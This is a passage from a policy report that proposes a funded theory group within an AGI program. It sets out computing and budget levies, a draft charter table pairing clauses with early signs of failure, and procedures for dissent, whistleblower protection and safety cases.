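The computing reserve in the table is probably too large. In Anthropic's study of automated alignment research, AI agents cost about $4 an hour. At that price, the $20 million reserve would buy five million hours of their work. If each of the 25 theorists checked that work for ten hours a week, 48 weeks a year, they would spend 12,000 hours a year on it, or one hour for every 417 hours of agents' work. A reserve of $2 million would still buy about 42 hours of agents' work for each hour of checking. Half a percent of the program's computing is therefore a reasonable start, though stronger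 agents may cost more, and a theorist may occasionally need a large experiment.

The reserve should be a share of the computing the program has each month. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team only a fixed amount.

A levy of 4%, or $40 million, would pay for 25 theorists at Anthropic's average cost, $2 million of computing, and about $6 million for visitors and for outsiders to check the group's most important results. The first year would require $114 million, more than 11% of that year's budget, to cover two years' money in advance ($80 million) and a reserve of $34 million, enough for a year of staff and computing. But a new program can rarely hire fast enough to spend its whole first budget, so the first year is probably the easiest time to set this money aside.

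### A draft charter

The clauses below turn these choices into an agreement that the program's director and the theory group's director could sign. The deadlines and percentages are starting guesses, and no historical group tested this combination.

| Subject | Clause | Early signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The group's director hires and dismisses theorists. The program's director appoints the group's director for five years, from three names that outside theorists propose. | Posts stay empty for six months while officials consider candidates. Most new theorists trained with the same few people. |
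| Assigned work | Each theorist spends up to one day a week following an experimental team and advising engineers. Only the group's director may assign more, for at most three months. | Theorists average more than a day a week. The director keeps renewing three-month jobs. Engineers stop asking questions. |
| Decisions | The group's director has a vote on the program's technical board. | The board first hears of large experiments after they have started. |
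| Funding | The program pays the group 4% of its budget, but at least $35 million and at most $50 million a year. It pays two years ahead and provides a year's reserve at the start. | The program starts paying monthly or asks for milestones. The group spends its reserve in an ordinary year. |
| Computing | The group gets 0.5% of the program's computing each month and may use the strongest models the program has. | Theorists wait more than a week for computing, or get only older models. |
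| Review | Five outsiders, including two experimenters and a member of a rival theory group, read the work after two years and after five. The program may close the group only after the five-year review. | Reviewers ask how many papers the group has written. The group has never abandoned a research direction. |
| Publication | Theorists may publish 30 days after submitting a paper, unless an official identifies a specific secret or danger in writing. Three outsiders with security clearances settle disputes within 60 days. | Critical papers take longer to clear than favorable ones. Theorists stop submitting papers. |

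If 4% of the program's budget ever exceeds $50 million, the excess should go to a second theory group with its own director. Otherwise the first group would tend to expand just because it had the money.

The review clause protects a bad group as well as a good one. A sponsor that follows it could spend about $200 million over five years, or 4% of the program's spending in that time, on theorists who achieve nothing. The two-year review would at least let the director replace the weakest research directions. A sponsor that can't accept such a loss should start with 12 theorists rather than shorten the term, because a group that expects to close after a year or two will choose problems it can finish by then.

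The charter also needs a way to handle a theorist who concludes that the program's main approach won't work. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes procedures that only report a disagreement to managers from those that try to resolve it, and recommends the second kind for an AGI project. The model is the procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. A panel of three people, who ideally know the subject and do not manage the complainant, reviews the complaint. The complainant can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and can appeal the decision.

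The charter should protect the jobs of theorists who complain, for example by requiring the panel's consent before anyone dismisses or reassigns them within two years of the complaint. Anonymity would rarely work in a group of 25, where everyone knows who holds an unusual opinion.

Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it may not cover an argument about a system that doesn't exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Until Congress adopts something similar, the theorists' contracts should include this protection.

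If no experiment can settle whether a theorist's argument is right, a panel may be unable to decide, so the rule for approving new systems becomes important. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, before each major step. The project could not go ahead without a convincing one. A dissenting theorist could then object by showing a serious gap in the safety case, which theorists are good at finding, without having to prove that the system will cause a disaster.

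Someone outside the program should check for the signs of failure every six months, because the group's director may not want to report them while negotiating a budget. Time records are probably the best place to start. The charter allows the group 25 person-days of assigned work a week. If the theorists report 40, the program has taken an extra 15 person-days, equal to three full-time people, without anyone having decided that it should.
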